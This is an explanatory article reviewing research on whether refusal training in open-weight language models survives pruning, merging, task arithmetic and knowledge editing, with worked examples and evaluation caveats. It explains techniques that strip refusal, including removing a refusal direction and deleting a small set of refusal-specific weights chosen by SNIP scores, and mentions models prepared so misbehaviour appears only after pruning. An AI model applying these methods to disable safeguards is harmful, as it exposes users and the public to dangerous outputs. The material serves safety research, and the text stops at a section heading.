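# Whether safety training survives merging, pruning and editing of a model's weights

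## What is weight surgery, and what would it mean for safety training to survive it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on several billion numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training. Near the end of training, most developers of chat models add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Many developers then publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can change them. Some people delete weights so that the model fits on a smaller machine, while others average several models into one or rewrite a single fact. Weight surgery means changing a trained model's weights directly in any of these ways, with little or no further training. People often do it for reasons unrelated to safety, and the effects of the safety training may or may not last.

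### Weights, activations and safety training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of weight matrix. The attention matrices carry information between positions in the text. Query and key matrices determine how strongly each position draws on earlier ones, and value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. The matrices of the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transform the numbers at each position separately. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) studies two common model families that have four attention matrices and three MLP matrices per layer. The models have 28 or 32 layers, so safety training could have changed any of about two hundred large matrices.

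Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Unlike weights, they change from one prompt to the next. In some kinds of surgery, a researcher finds a pattern in the activations, then changes the weights so that the pattern no longer appears.

Pretraining sets the weights by making the model predict the next word fragment across a very large amount of text. Safety training then adjusts them by the same method. For each example, an algorithm computes how a tiny change in each weight would alter a score, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. In supervised training, the score is the probability of an answer written in advance, such as a polite refusal. Preference training takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement training, the model produces its own answers, and a reward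 for each determines which way the weights move. The dataset can be fairly small. RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the models that Zong and colleagues study, had safety training on about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them plain harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a refusal). All these stages change the same matrices that grammar and arithmetic depend on, rather than adding a separate safety component, so an operation aimed at something else may also disturb refusal.

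### Pruning, merging, task arithmetic and knowledge editing

Pruning, or sparsification, sets some weights to zero or removes whole units or layers to save memory and computation. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a model with eight billion weights keeps four billion at 50% sparsity. The simplest rule for choosing weights is to remove those closest to zero, on the theory that they contribute least. Scattered zeros save memory only if the software stores the weights in a format that skips them, so some methods remove weights in regular patterns or take out entire rows of a weight matrix.

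Model merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same architecture into one, in the simplest case by averaging each weight with its counterparts. The result costs no more to run than a single parent. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why the parents usually need a common ancestor. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary: swap two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes exactly the same thing. Two models trained from scratch will therefore have similar features in different places, and averaging them blends unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model inherit its ordering. They also lie close together, which limits the damage. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights and ℒ is the loss, the error score that training reduces, then

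ℒ(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − ½(ℒ(θ₁) + ℒ(θ₂)) ≤ (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L bounds how sharply the loss curves. The bound compares the merged model with the mean of its parents, and that is cold comfort for safety. If one parent refuses harmful requests and the other does not, the mean is already halfway to losing the behaviour.

Task arithmetic treats the effect of fine-tuning as something to add or subtract. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from:

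τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

Anyone can then apply it to a model of the same architecture, with a scaling factor λ:

θ(new) = θ + λτ

With λ = 1 and the original model, this gives back the fine-tuned model; a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model reduced its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Safety training also has a task vector, which someone could add to a model or subtract from it.

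Knowledge editing alters what a model says about one fact by making a small computed change to its weights. Suppose a company has a new chief executive. The company's name produces an activation vector k at the input of some MLP matrix W, and later layers turn the output Wk into the old executive's name. A common approach solves for a small correction Δ such that (W + Δ)k leads to the new name, while the outputs for other inputs change as little as possible. Editing is attractive because it can correct an outdated model without retraining.

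Further fine-tuning also changes weights, but it does so through many small corrective steps based on examples. Surgery computes the new weights directly from the old ones, sometimes with the help of a few hundred sample texts. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), MergeKit, a popular merging tool, needs only a short recipe file and the source models' weight files; it does no training. The distinction isn't sharp, since Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing on held-out data, and people sometimes fine-tune a pruned model briefly to repair it. Still, if an operation involves no training and damages some behaviour, the damage goes unrepaired unless someone thinks to test for it.

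### Who operates on open models

Much of this activity takes place around Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the descent of 1.86 million models there and found that merges were much rarer than other derivatives, such as fine-tuned versions. They could count only the parentage that uploaders had recorded, so they may have missed some merges. Still, merged models have reached top positions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, according to Song and Zheng. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice.

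People mostly perform weight surgery for practical reasons. Pruning makes a model cheaper to run, and merging lets a hobbyist combine one model's Japanese with another's mathematics on consumer hardware. Some people set out to remove safety behaviour. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with safety behaviour removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, from at least 1,055 producers, plus 547 merges. The count includes models made by ordinary fine-tuning, which is not weight surgery.

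### Three things that may survive

Refusing harmful requests is the easiest part of safety training to observe, and most experiments test it. A researcher asks the model for something dangerous and sees whether it declines.

Recognising harm is different from refusing, because a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signals for harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. Activations at the last word fragment of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. Activations at the end of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, clustered by whether the model would refuse. The team then appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the activations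 along the direction for each signal. The model's answer flipped to yes when they pushed along the harmfulness direction but generally stayed at no when they pushed along the refusal direction, although that second push makes a model refuse harmless requests when the question is absent. Fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports a similar split in OLMo-3, a model whose developer also publishes checkpoints from the middle of training. Removing the refusal direction, a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests differ, cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but hardly changed the model's score on moral judgment (0.73 against 0.75). The result is suggestive at best, because the model refused little to begin with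 and this is a single model with seven billion weights. Still, the checkpoints offer an explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the model's representation of moral content kept a similarity of about 0.76 to its pretrained form through all the later training, while the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest pretrained counterpart. The model's recognition of moral content came mostly from pretraining and its refusal mostly from later training, so surgery that undoes the later training could plausibly remove refusal and leave recognition in place.

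A broad disposition to behave well, meaning how the model acts when nobody asks for anything forbidden, is the hardest of the three to test. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two open models with versions from which one uploader had removed the refusal direction. All four predicted weekly whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, making 21,600 decisions in total. The task never triggered a refusal, but the altered models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma pair and 7.4 in the Qwen pair. General damage is an unlikely cause, because the two Qwen versions scored the same on following the task's instructions. A refusal test would have missed this shift, though predicting more rises is not in itself misbehaviour.

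Tests can also miss more worrying shifts. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that were trained on such code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that instruction, they misbehave less on the standard test questions, but the misbehaviour returns when a prompt merely mentions that the model writes insecure code. These models were changed by fine-tuning, not surgery, but after surgery too, good answers to one set of questions are weak evidence about a model's disposition.

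### How researchers measure survival

The main measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers compute it on plain requests or on adversarially disguised ones, for example with a role-play or a strange string of characters. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, has 538 plain queries and 8,877 transformed ones covering 21 attack methods. Both kinds are worth testing after surgery, because a model might still refuse a plain request but answer disguised ones that it used to refuse.

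Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Tests for it use harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. Over-refusal can rise along with the refusal of harmful requests. When Zong and colleagues copied all the MLP matrices of RealSafe-R1-7B into the corresponding model without its safety training, the hybrid refused 19 of 30 harmful requests from one benchmark and also 11 of 30 harmless ones. A study with no harmless prompts cannot detect this. *Who Judges the Judges?* has none, and it warns against reading its keyword-based proxy as a true over-refusal rate.

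Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, which researchers measure with benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning or instruction following. Perplexity is a cruder check, useful for spotting a badly damaged model.

Researchers can sort thousands of answers into refusals and compliance with keyword matching or a model judge. Keyword matching looks for phrases such as "I cannot". A model judge is a second language model that reads each answer and classifies it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses both, because keyword matching does not show whether an answer is coherent or harmful. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tells its judge to ignore disclaimers and to count an answer as compliance only if it would substantially help the user.

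The two methods of scoring answers err in opposite directions when a model is damaged. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (2024) describes a keyword rule that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish makes a model look dangerous. A judge that checks whether the answer gives real help will rate the same gibberish as safe.

Even on coherent text, the methods disagree. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites earlier measurements of agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword matching scored 0.37, the judge model WildGuard 0.61, and judges fine-tuned for the task about 0.81. In Young's own tests on models with refusal removed, keyword counts matched WildGuard on average but differed by a mean of 7 percentage points per model, enough to reverse a close comparison. *LLM-Safety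 Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found that the gap between two widely used judges varied with the model and the attack, so a judge's bias may not cancel out when one compares a model before and after surgery.

The audit with the worst results is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked four model judges against 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance on the outputs of attacked models. It proposes multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest ranked weakest after this correction. However, the humans labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out the easy refusals, so a judge that does badly on these answers may do tolerably on a whole test run. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports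 better results. Its main judge agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers, and the human raters found only 4 of 67 flagged answers incoherent. Judges can evidently work well, but a study has to show that its own judge does so on its own altered models.

### A damaged model that looks safe

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory prunes a chat model in two ways and gives each version 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones and a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

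| Model | Harmful requests answered (model judge) | Harmful requests answered (keyword matching) | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 12% | 5% | 65% |
| Pruned version A | 1% | 98% | 0% | 26% |
| Pruned version B | 1% | 2% | 94% | 61% |

The model judge gives both versions an attack success rate of 1%, down from 10%, and a careless researcher could conclude that pruning improves safety. Version A produces incoherent text. Only the knowledge test or a glance at the outputs reveals this damage, because version A doesn't refuse the harmless prompts. Version B responds to nearly everything with an apology. Its knowledge score holds up because the test compares the probabilities of four letters and never requires a written answer, so the harmless prompts are needed to reveal the damage. A study that includes only one of these controls can still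 miss the damage.

Ilharco and colleagues produced something close to version A in their experiments. As a comparison with task vectors, they trained GPT-2 Large to increase its error on the toxic comments. Toxic outputs dropped to 0.0%, lower than with the task vector, but perplexity rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

A claim about particular weights needs a further control, the removal of a random set of equal size. Suppose that deleting a chosen 3% of the weights raises the attack success rate from 10% to 40%. If deleting a random 3% raises it to 38%, the model is fragile and the choice of weights hardly mattered. If the random deletion raises it only to 11%, the chosen weights have something to do with refusal. The two sets should match in magnitude as well as number, because deleting large weights disturbs a layer more than deleting the same number of small ones. Ilharco and colleagues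 matched their random vector to the task vector's magnitude layer by layer. Adding it left toxicity at 4.8% and perplexity at 16.4, both unchanged.

People also need to check the judge by reading a sample of answers from the altered models. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) selected its judge against 100 hand-checked labels, after noting that standard judges often flag answers that open with "Sure" and then refuse. It also reports a coherence score from 1 to 5 beside the attack success rate, and the coherence score would catch version A at once.

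Finally, everything except the weights has to stay the same, which is hard to ensure with models from public repositories. Fafuła found that the altered Gemma model came with an outdated prompt template, which had garbled the instructions throughout a full run. He discarded that run and repeated it with identical prompts for both versions.

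## Does pruning a model to save memory weaken its refusals?

Pruning for efficiency often weakens refusals, but how much varies widely. In tests from 2026, one model with eight billion weights kept nearly all of its safety score after losing half its weights, while a model of similar size lost almost a quarter of its score. Four much smaller models stopped refusing many unsafe prompts after losing a few layers each. The usual checks can miss this because developers of compression methods mostly try to keep perplexity steady, as Xu, Gupta and colleagues note in *Beyond Perplexity* (2024).

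### How pruning methods choose weights

Removing the weights closest to zero, a rule called magnitude pruning, goes wrong when a small weight multiplies an input that is always large, because that weight contributes a lot to the layer's output. Wanda takes the inputs into account. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and measures how large each input to a weight matrix tends to be. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, give its score for each weight as

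S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over the calibration text. For each output, Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring share of the weights that feed it and leaves the others as they were.

SparseGPT also uses calibration data, but it adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. Its score, as Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues set it out in *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), is

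W_ij² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]_jj

where X holds the calibration inputs and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse computable. If the inputs were uncorrelated and λ were zero, this would be the square of Wanda's score. After each deletion, SparseGPT changes the remaining weights so that the layer's outputs on the calibration data stay close to the originals.

A made-up matrix with rows (4, 1) and (−3, 2) shows the difference. If the calibration data is a single word fragment with inputs 1 and 5, the outputs are 4×1 + 1×5 = 9 and −3×1 + 2×5 = 7. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning deletes the two smallest weights, 1 and 2. Wanda's scores are 4 and 5 in the first row and 3 and 10 in the second, so it deletes the 4 and the −3 instead. SparseGPT deletes the same two weights as Wanda, then changes the remaining weights from 1 to 1.8 and from 2 to 1.4, which keeps the outputs at 9 and 7.

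| Method | Matrix after pruning | Outputs for inputs (1, 5) | Outputs for inputs (10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1), (−3, 2) | 9, 7 | 45, −20 |
| Magnitude | (4, 0), (−3, 0) | 4, −3 | 40, −30 |
| Wanda | (0, 1), (0, 2) | 5, 10 | 5, 10 |
| SparseGPT | (0, 1.8), (0, 1.4) | 9, 7 | 9, 7 |

On the calibration input, Wanda does better than magnitude pruning, and SparseGPT reproduces the original outputs exactly. But suppose the first input is small on ordinary text and jumps to 10 when a request is harmful. The original outputs change sharply, while those of Wanda and SparseGPT stay the same, because both methods have deleted every weight that multiplies the first input. A real matrix has thousands of inputs, so the loss would be partial. Still, neither method can detect that an input matters for refusal unless the calibration text shows it. The default calibration text is 128 passages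 of 2,048 word fragments each, according to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025). The passages come from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, few of which consist of a harmful request and a refusal.

Both methods can delete weights anywhere in a matrix or follow a fixed pattern. In the common 2:4 pattern, two of every four consecutive weights are zero, which some Nvidia processors can use to run faster. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) measured the speed gain in *UniComp* on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Zeroing half of the weights at scattered positions raised output from about 41,500 to 42,300 word fragments per second, while the 2:4 pattern raised it to about 71,200. Neither reduced memory use in this test, because the files still stored the zeros.

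Structured pruning removes larger units, such as attention heads or rows of a matrix. Depth pruning removes whole layers, so the model shrinks and needs no special software. One common rule, Block Influence, scores a layer as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output activations. A layer that barely changes its input scores near zero and is removed first.

### Light pruning and jailbreaks

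In 2024, Hasan and colleagues reported that light pruning could make a model refuse harmful requests more often. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as cybercrime and hate speech, and inserted each into ten jailbreak prompts, for a total of 2,250 tests. They used the pruning method Wanda on three models with seven billion weights: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They removed 10, 20 or 30% of the weights in the attention matrices only, because this had improved safety more than pruning the MLP matrices or the whole model. Attention matrices hold about a third of the weights in LLaMA-2 Chat, so removing 20% of their weights removes less than a tenth of the model.

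Of the three models, LLaMA-2 Chat had the most safety training and refused most often before pruning. Its refusal rate also rose the most, by an average of 8.5% across the five categories. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% at 20% sparsity, so the model had not simply stopped understanding the prompts. At 30% sparsity, however, it refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna improved up to 20% sparsity, and Mistral, which in some categories often refused nothing, hardly changed.

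The scoring method makes the improvement at 20% pruning more believable and the decline at 30% less so. A model judge sorted answers into refused, incomplete and correct, and the team counted incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks. A model that had only become less capable would therefore look less safe. This could explain part of the decline, but not the improvement.

Two further tests add little evidence. When the team put tasks from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, into the same jailbreaks, LLaMA-2 Chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. An automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request succeeded on 4 of 10 tasks before pruning, none at 30% sparsity and 4 again at 40%. The team treats the 30% result as statistically significant, but ten tasks at each of four sparsity levels are too few to distinguish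 an effect from chance.

### Removing half the weights

Research on pruning without retraining usually aims for 50% sparsity, according to *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025). Von Rad and colleagues tested the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT at this level on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Their safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unpruned model's.

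| Pruning | Llama: knowledge | Llama: safety | Qwen: knowledge | Qwen: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, scattered | 84 | 101 | 90 | 77 |
| SparseGPT, scattered | 86 | 101 | 93 | 78 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61 | 96 | 83 | 89 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68 | 99 | 85 | 92 |

Llama lost more knowledge than Qwen but kept more of its safety score. Across 17 pairs of model and compression method, including methods other than pruning, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, which is close to zero. A pruned model's benchmark scores therefore don't predict how well its refusals have held up.

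However, Llama's result may make pruning look safer than it is. Pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern cut the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77% to 4%, so it may have been unable to give useful help with any request, harmful or not. The classifier that scored the jailbreak answers was also unreliable, agreeing with human labels on only 8 of 13 samples. In one case it marked a refusal as harmful because the model had followed the prompt's instruction to replace letters with digits.

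### Removing whole layers

The largest recent losses of refusals come from depth pruning, which removes whole layers. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed two of 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models' refusal rates on 100 unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% before pruning to 29–51% afterwards.

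These models also lost most of their measured ability to use software tools and do mathematics. In every family, scores for calling tools in the right format fell to 5% or less of the original, and mathematics scores fell to 7% or less. A response counted as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases, so incoherent text without those phrases would count as an answer. The team compared this rule with human labels for 240 responses and found 92% agreement. They did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so the results show that refusals became much rarer but not how dangerous the models became.

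Short retraining after pruning, known as healing, restored much of the lost refusal behavior. The team trained each pruned model on examples totaling a million word fragments, divided equally among five skills and a general pool. One of the skills was refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, and the unpruned model wrote the target answers. Pruning had cut a balanced safety score, the average of the shares of unsafe prompts refused and harmless prompts answered, to 75–85% of its original value, and healing raised it to 96–104%.

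The balanced score doesn't show the trade-off between refusing unsafe prompts and refusing harmless ones. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Healing with the equal mixture restored both kinds of refusal, and the model then refused 59% of harmless prompts. The team also tested a planner that allocated the training data according to how quickly each skill recovered in short trials. For Qwen, it allocated no data to safety examples, and the healed model refused only 6% of harmless prompts but also only 50% of unsafe ones. The two healed models had nearly the same balanced scores, 96% and 99% of the original. SmolLM2 refused 75% of unsafe and 21% of harmless prompts after healing with the equal mixture, compared with 43% and 8% after healing with a version of the planner. Healing can evidently restore refusal, but the choice of training data affects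 how much of it returns and how many harmless prompts the model refuses.

### Losing refusal while ability holds

Dhoka and colleagues' models were so badly damaged that lost refusal could be just one symptom of a general collapse. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) examines an operation that closely resembles pruning but leaves the weights unchanged and the model's abilities almost intact. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word fragment. To save time, an operator can set the model to use about two thirds of the usual number.

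The team did this to nine models and compared their answers to 472 harmful requests, prompt by prompt, with those of the unaltered versions. Under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the attack success rate rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while their MMLU accuracy dropped by less than two points. Rerunning the original models with the prompts in a different order never changed the net rate by more than 2.75 points, too little to explain these increases. Two other models became safer. Most of the increase disappeared when the models used all their experts for the prompt and the first eight word fragments of the answer. This suggests that the cut disturbed the start of the response, where a model either refuses or begins to comply.

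Some developers permanently delete experts from a mixture-of-experts model, which changes its weights. *RAZOR* (2026), which presents a method for this, warns that deleting experts can alter safety-related responses even when the model still performs well on tasks overall.

### Bias, toxicity and other traits

Refusal is only one result of safety training, and other traits respond differently to pruning. Xu and colleagues used four methods to prune LLaMA-2, which had no instruction tuning, and TÜLU-2, a fine-tuned version of it, at sparsities from 10 to 60%. Toxicity scores fell as sparsity rose, but only because the text was breaking down. Under heavy magnitude pruning, the scores were close to zero because the output was no longer language. Bias in multiple-choice answers stayed level or rose for every method except magnitude pruning. In a typical question, Susie and Charles are taking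 a driving test, and the model must choose who is likely to fail, though the text gives no reason to pick either. Answering doesn't require fluent text, so broken output is less likely to disguise the bias.

More recent results on SparseGPT are mixed. Proskurina and colleagues pruned several models to only 25% sparsity and counted how often each one correctly said that the answer was not stated. On UnQover, one of their two bias tests of this kind, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 73% to 71% with SparseGPT, 62% with Wanda and 51% with magnitude pruning. Llama-3.1-8B improved on UnQover, from 30% to 36% with SparseGPT and 42% with Wanda, but both methods lowered its score on BBQ, the other test, from 76% to about 68%.

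Someone who needs a small model could also use one that was small from the start. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but did not test refusal. Pruning lowered the average score of all three larger models, most of all in the 2:4 pattern. Gemma-1.1-7B, for example, fell from 64% to 54% with SparseGPT. The paper therefore recommends quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and deletes none. A quantized Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 64%, compared with 45 to 52% for four models of at most half a billion weights. That lead depends on which model is quantized. The versions of Qwen2.5 with three and seven billion weights scored about 55%, mainly because of low fairness scores, so a quantized version of either would have beaten the best small model by just a few points.

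Low-rank factorisation, another way to shrink a model, replaces an n × m weight matrix with the product of an n × r matrix and an r × m matrix, which together hold r(n + m) numbers. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, r = 1,024 halves the count from 16.8 to 8.4 million. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, found that models compressed this way generally resisted adversarial changes to their input better than the originals. But they leaked personal details from a conversation more readily and did worse on fairness. Their moral judgments also got worse, though they partly recovered when the prompt included worked examples. The robustness result comes from classification tasks with subtly altered wording, and one of the two compressed models, LLaMA-2 13B Base, never had safety training. These findings are therefore little evidence of whether refusal would survive.

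### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the model each study removed. Hasan and colleagues saw gains after deleting less than a tenth of a model, whereas most other experiments delete half. Xu and colleagues found that pruned models began to behave very differently from the originals at about 40% sparsity. Depth pruning can change a model abruptly. In Dhoka and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B kept at least three quarters of every skill except mathematics with one layer removed, but lost all of its tool-calling ability with two removed.

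Calibration data matters too, as the toy example suggests. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran Wanda at 50% sparsity with two kinds of calibration text: harmful requests with refusals, or ordinary instructions with everything related to safety removed. On LLaMA-2, plain harmful requests succeeded 17% of the time in both cases, against 16% before pruning. But requests with adversarial suffixes succeeded 9% of the time before pruning, 13% after pruning with refusal examples and 24% after pruning without them. For Llama-3, the figures were 1%, 4% and 13%. The refusal examples came from the same collection as the test prompts, so they may help less with unfamiliar requests.

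The choice of calibration text should matter more for SparseGPT, which also uses it to adjust the remaining weights. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared calibration sets at 60% sparsity on tests of ability, not refusal. The best and worst sets differed by 18.8 points with SparseGPT and by 4.4 with Wanda. Proskurina and colleagues used this sensitivity by adding pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention and penalising changes in how the model distinguishes them. Llama-3.1-8B's score on UnQover rose from 36% with ordinary SparseGPT to 60%, twice the unpruned model's score. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar method that can protect refusal. However, Dhoka and colleagues included safety examples in the calibration data when they chose which layers to remove, and refusals still collapsed.

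The strength of the original safety training probably matters too, but the evidence is thin. Hasan and colleagues' best-trained model gained the most, and their least safe one stayed the same partly because it had few refusals to lose. In Potraghloo and colleagues' experiment, the largest loss occurred in a model that already answered 47% of the jailbreak prompts before the change. But models from different developers differ in many other ways, and none of these studies varied the safety training of a single model while keeping everything else fixed. Egashira and colleagues also show that someone can prepare a model so that bad behaviour appears only after pruning.

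The method used to judge answers can determine whether pruning appears to weaken or strengthen refusals. Chhabra and Khalili used keyword matching and found that magnitude pruning raised LLaMA-2's attack success rate on plain requests from 16 to 60%, but some of the increase may come from gibberish. Xu and colleagues' toxicity classifiers erred in the other direction. Broken text can also look like a refusal, so *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores coherence separately. Dhoka and colleagues discovered that their phrase list had missed every refusal with a curly apostrophe, the kind that Llama-3.2 produces. Even good automated judges sometimes overstate the increase. When human annotators labelled the answers from Qwen1.5-MoE, the increase that Potraghloo and colleagues had measured fell from 18.4 points to 13.6, which is still large.

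## Can removing a few chosen weights remove refusal?

Removing a few chosen weights can remove refusal, at least in Llama 2 chat, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) deleted 2.4% of the weights in the seven-billion-parameter version, choosing those that mattered more for refusals than for ordinary answers. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about zero to 92%. The claim that safety is sparse, meaning that it depends on a small share of the weights, comes from this paper. The researchers describe the damage to utility as mild in their abstract, but the model lost about a third of its measured margin over guessing. Later work on other models supports only parts of the result.

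### Estimating what a weight contributes to refusals

Pruning for efficiency deletes the weights with the lowest importance scores. To find out which weights refusal depends on, Wei and colleagues scored each weight's importance to refusals and deleted the highest-scoring ones instead. They took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, set 100 aside for testing and recorded Llama 2 chat's refusals of the rest. For comparison, they used ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety.

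Their main score, SNIP, comes from earlier research on pruning. It estimates how much the loss would change if one weight became zero. Here the loss ℒ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded refusal, so it rises as the refusal becomes less likely. The gradient ∂ℒ/∂w is the slope of the loss, or how fast it changes as the weight w changes. Setting w to zero moves it by −w, and following the slope over that distance gives an estimated change of −w × ∂ℒ/∂w. SNIP ignores the sign and averages over the examples:

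I(w) = average of |w × ∂ℒ/∂w|

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 therefore scores 0.1. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line. It takes little compute because one calculation gives the gradients of all the weights at once, whereas nobody could test billions of deletions one by one. But the actual loss is curved, and deleting many weights together can have effects that the separate scores don't predict. Because the score ignores the sign, a weight whose deletion would strengthen refusals can score as high as one whose deletion would weaken them. The scores only suggest candidates, so the team had to delete those weights and test the model.

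### Separating refusal from general ability

A model has to understand a request before it can decline it, so many of the weights that matter for refusals matter for everything else too. Wei and colleagues therefore gave each weight two scores, one computed on refusals and one on ordinary answers. Within each row of a matrix, they listed the top q% of weights by safety score, then struck out any that were also in the top p% by utility score. The weights left over are the set difference:

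S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

The table applies this to ten invented weights. It shows the gradients without their signs.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on refusals | Safety score | Gradient on ordinary answers | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
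| 5 | −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 7 | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 9 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

If each list holds three weights, the safety list is weights 1, 2 and 5, and the utility list is weights 1, 3 and 7. Weight 1 matters most for refusals, but it matters even more for everything else. Because it is on both lists, the method keeps it and deletes only weights 2 and 5. Deleting the whole safety list would remove a total safety score of 0.99 and a total utility score of 0.59. Deleting only weights 2 and 5 removes a safety score of 0.54 and a utility score of 0.05.

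The same subtraction can be used to compare other behaviours, and some researchers have used it to target the weights behind harmful answers. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) applies it to models trained for step-by-step reasoning, removing neurons that matter for reasoning but not for refusals. This made the models safer, while removing random neurons made no difference.

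### The low-rank version

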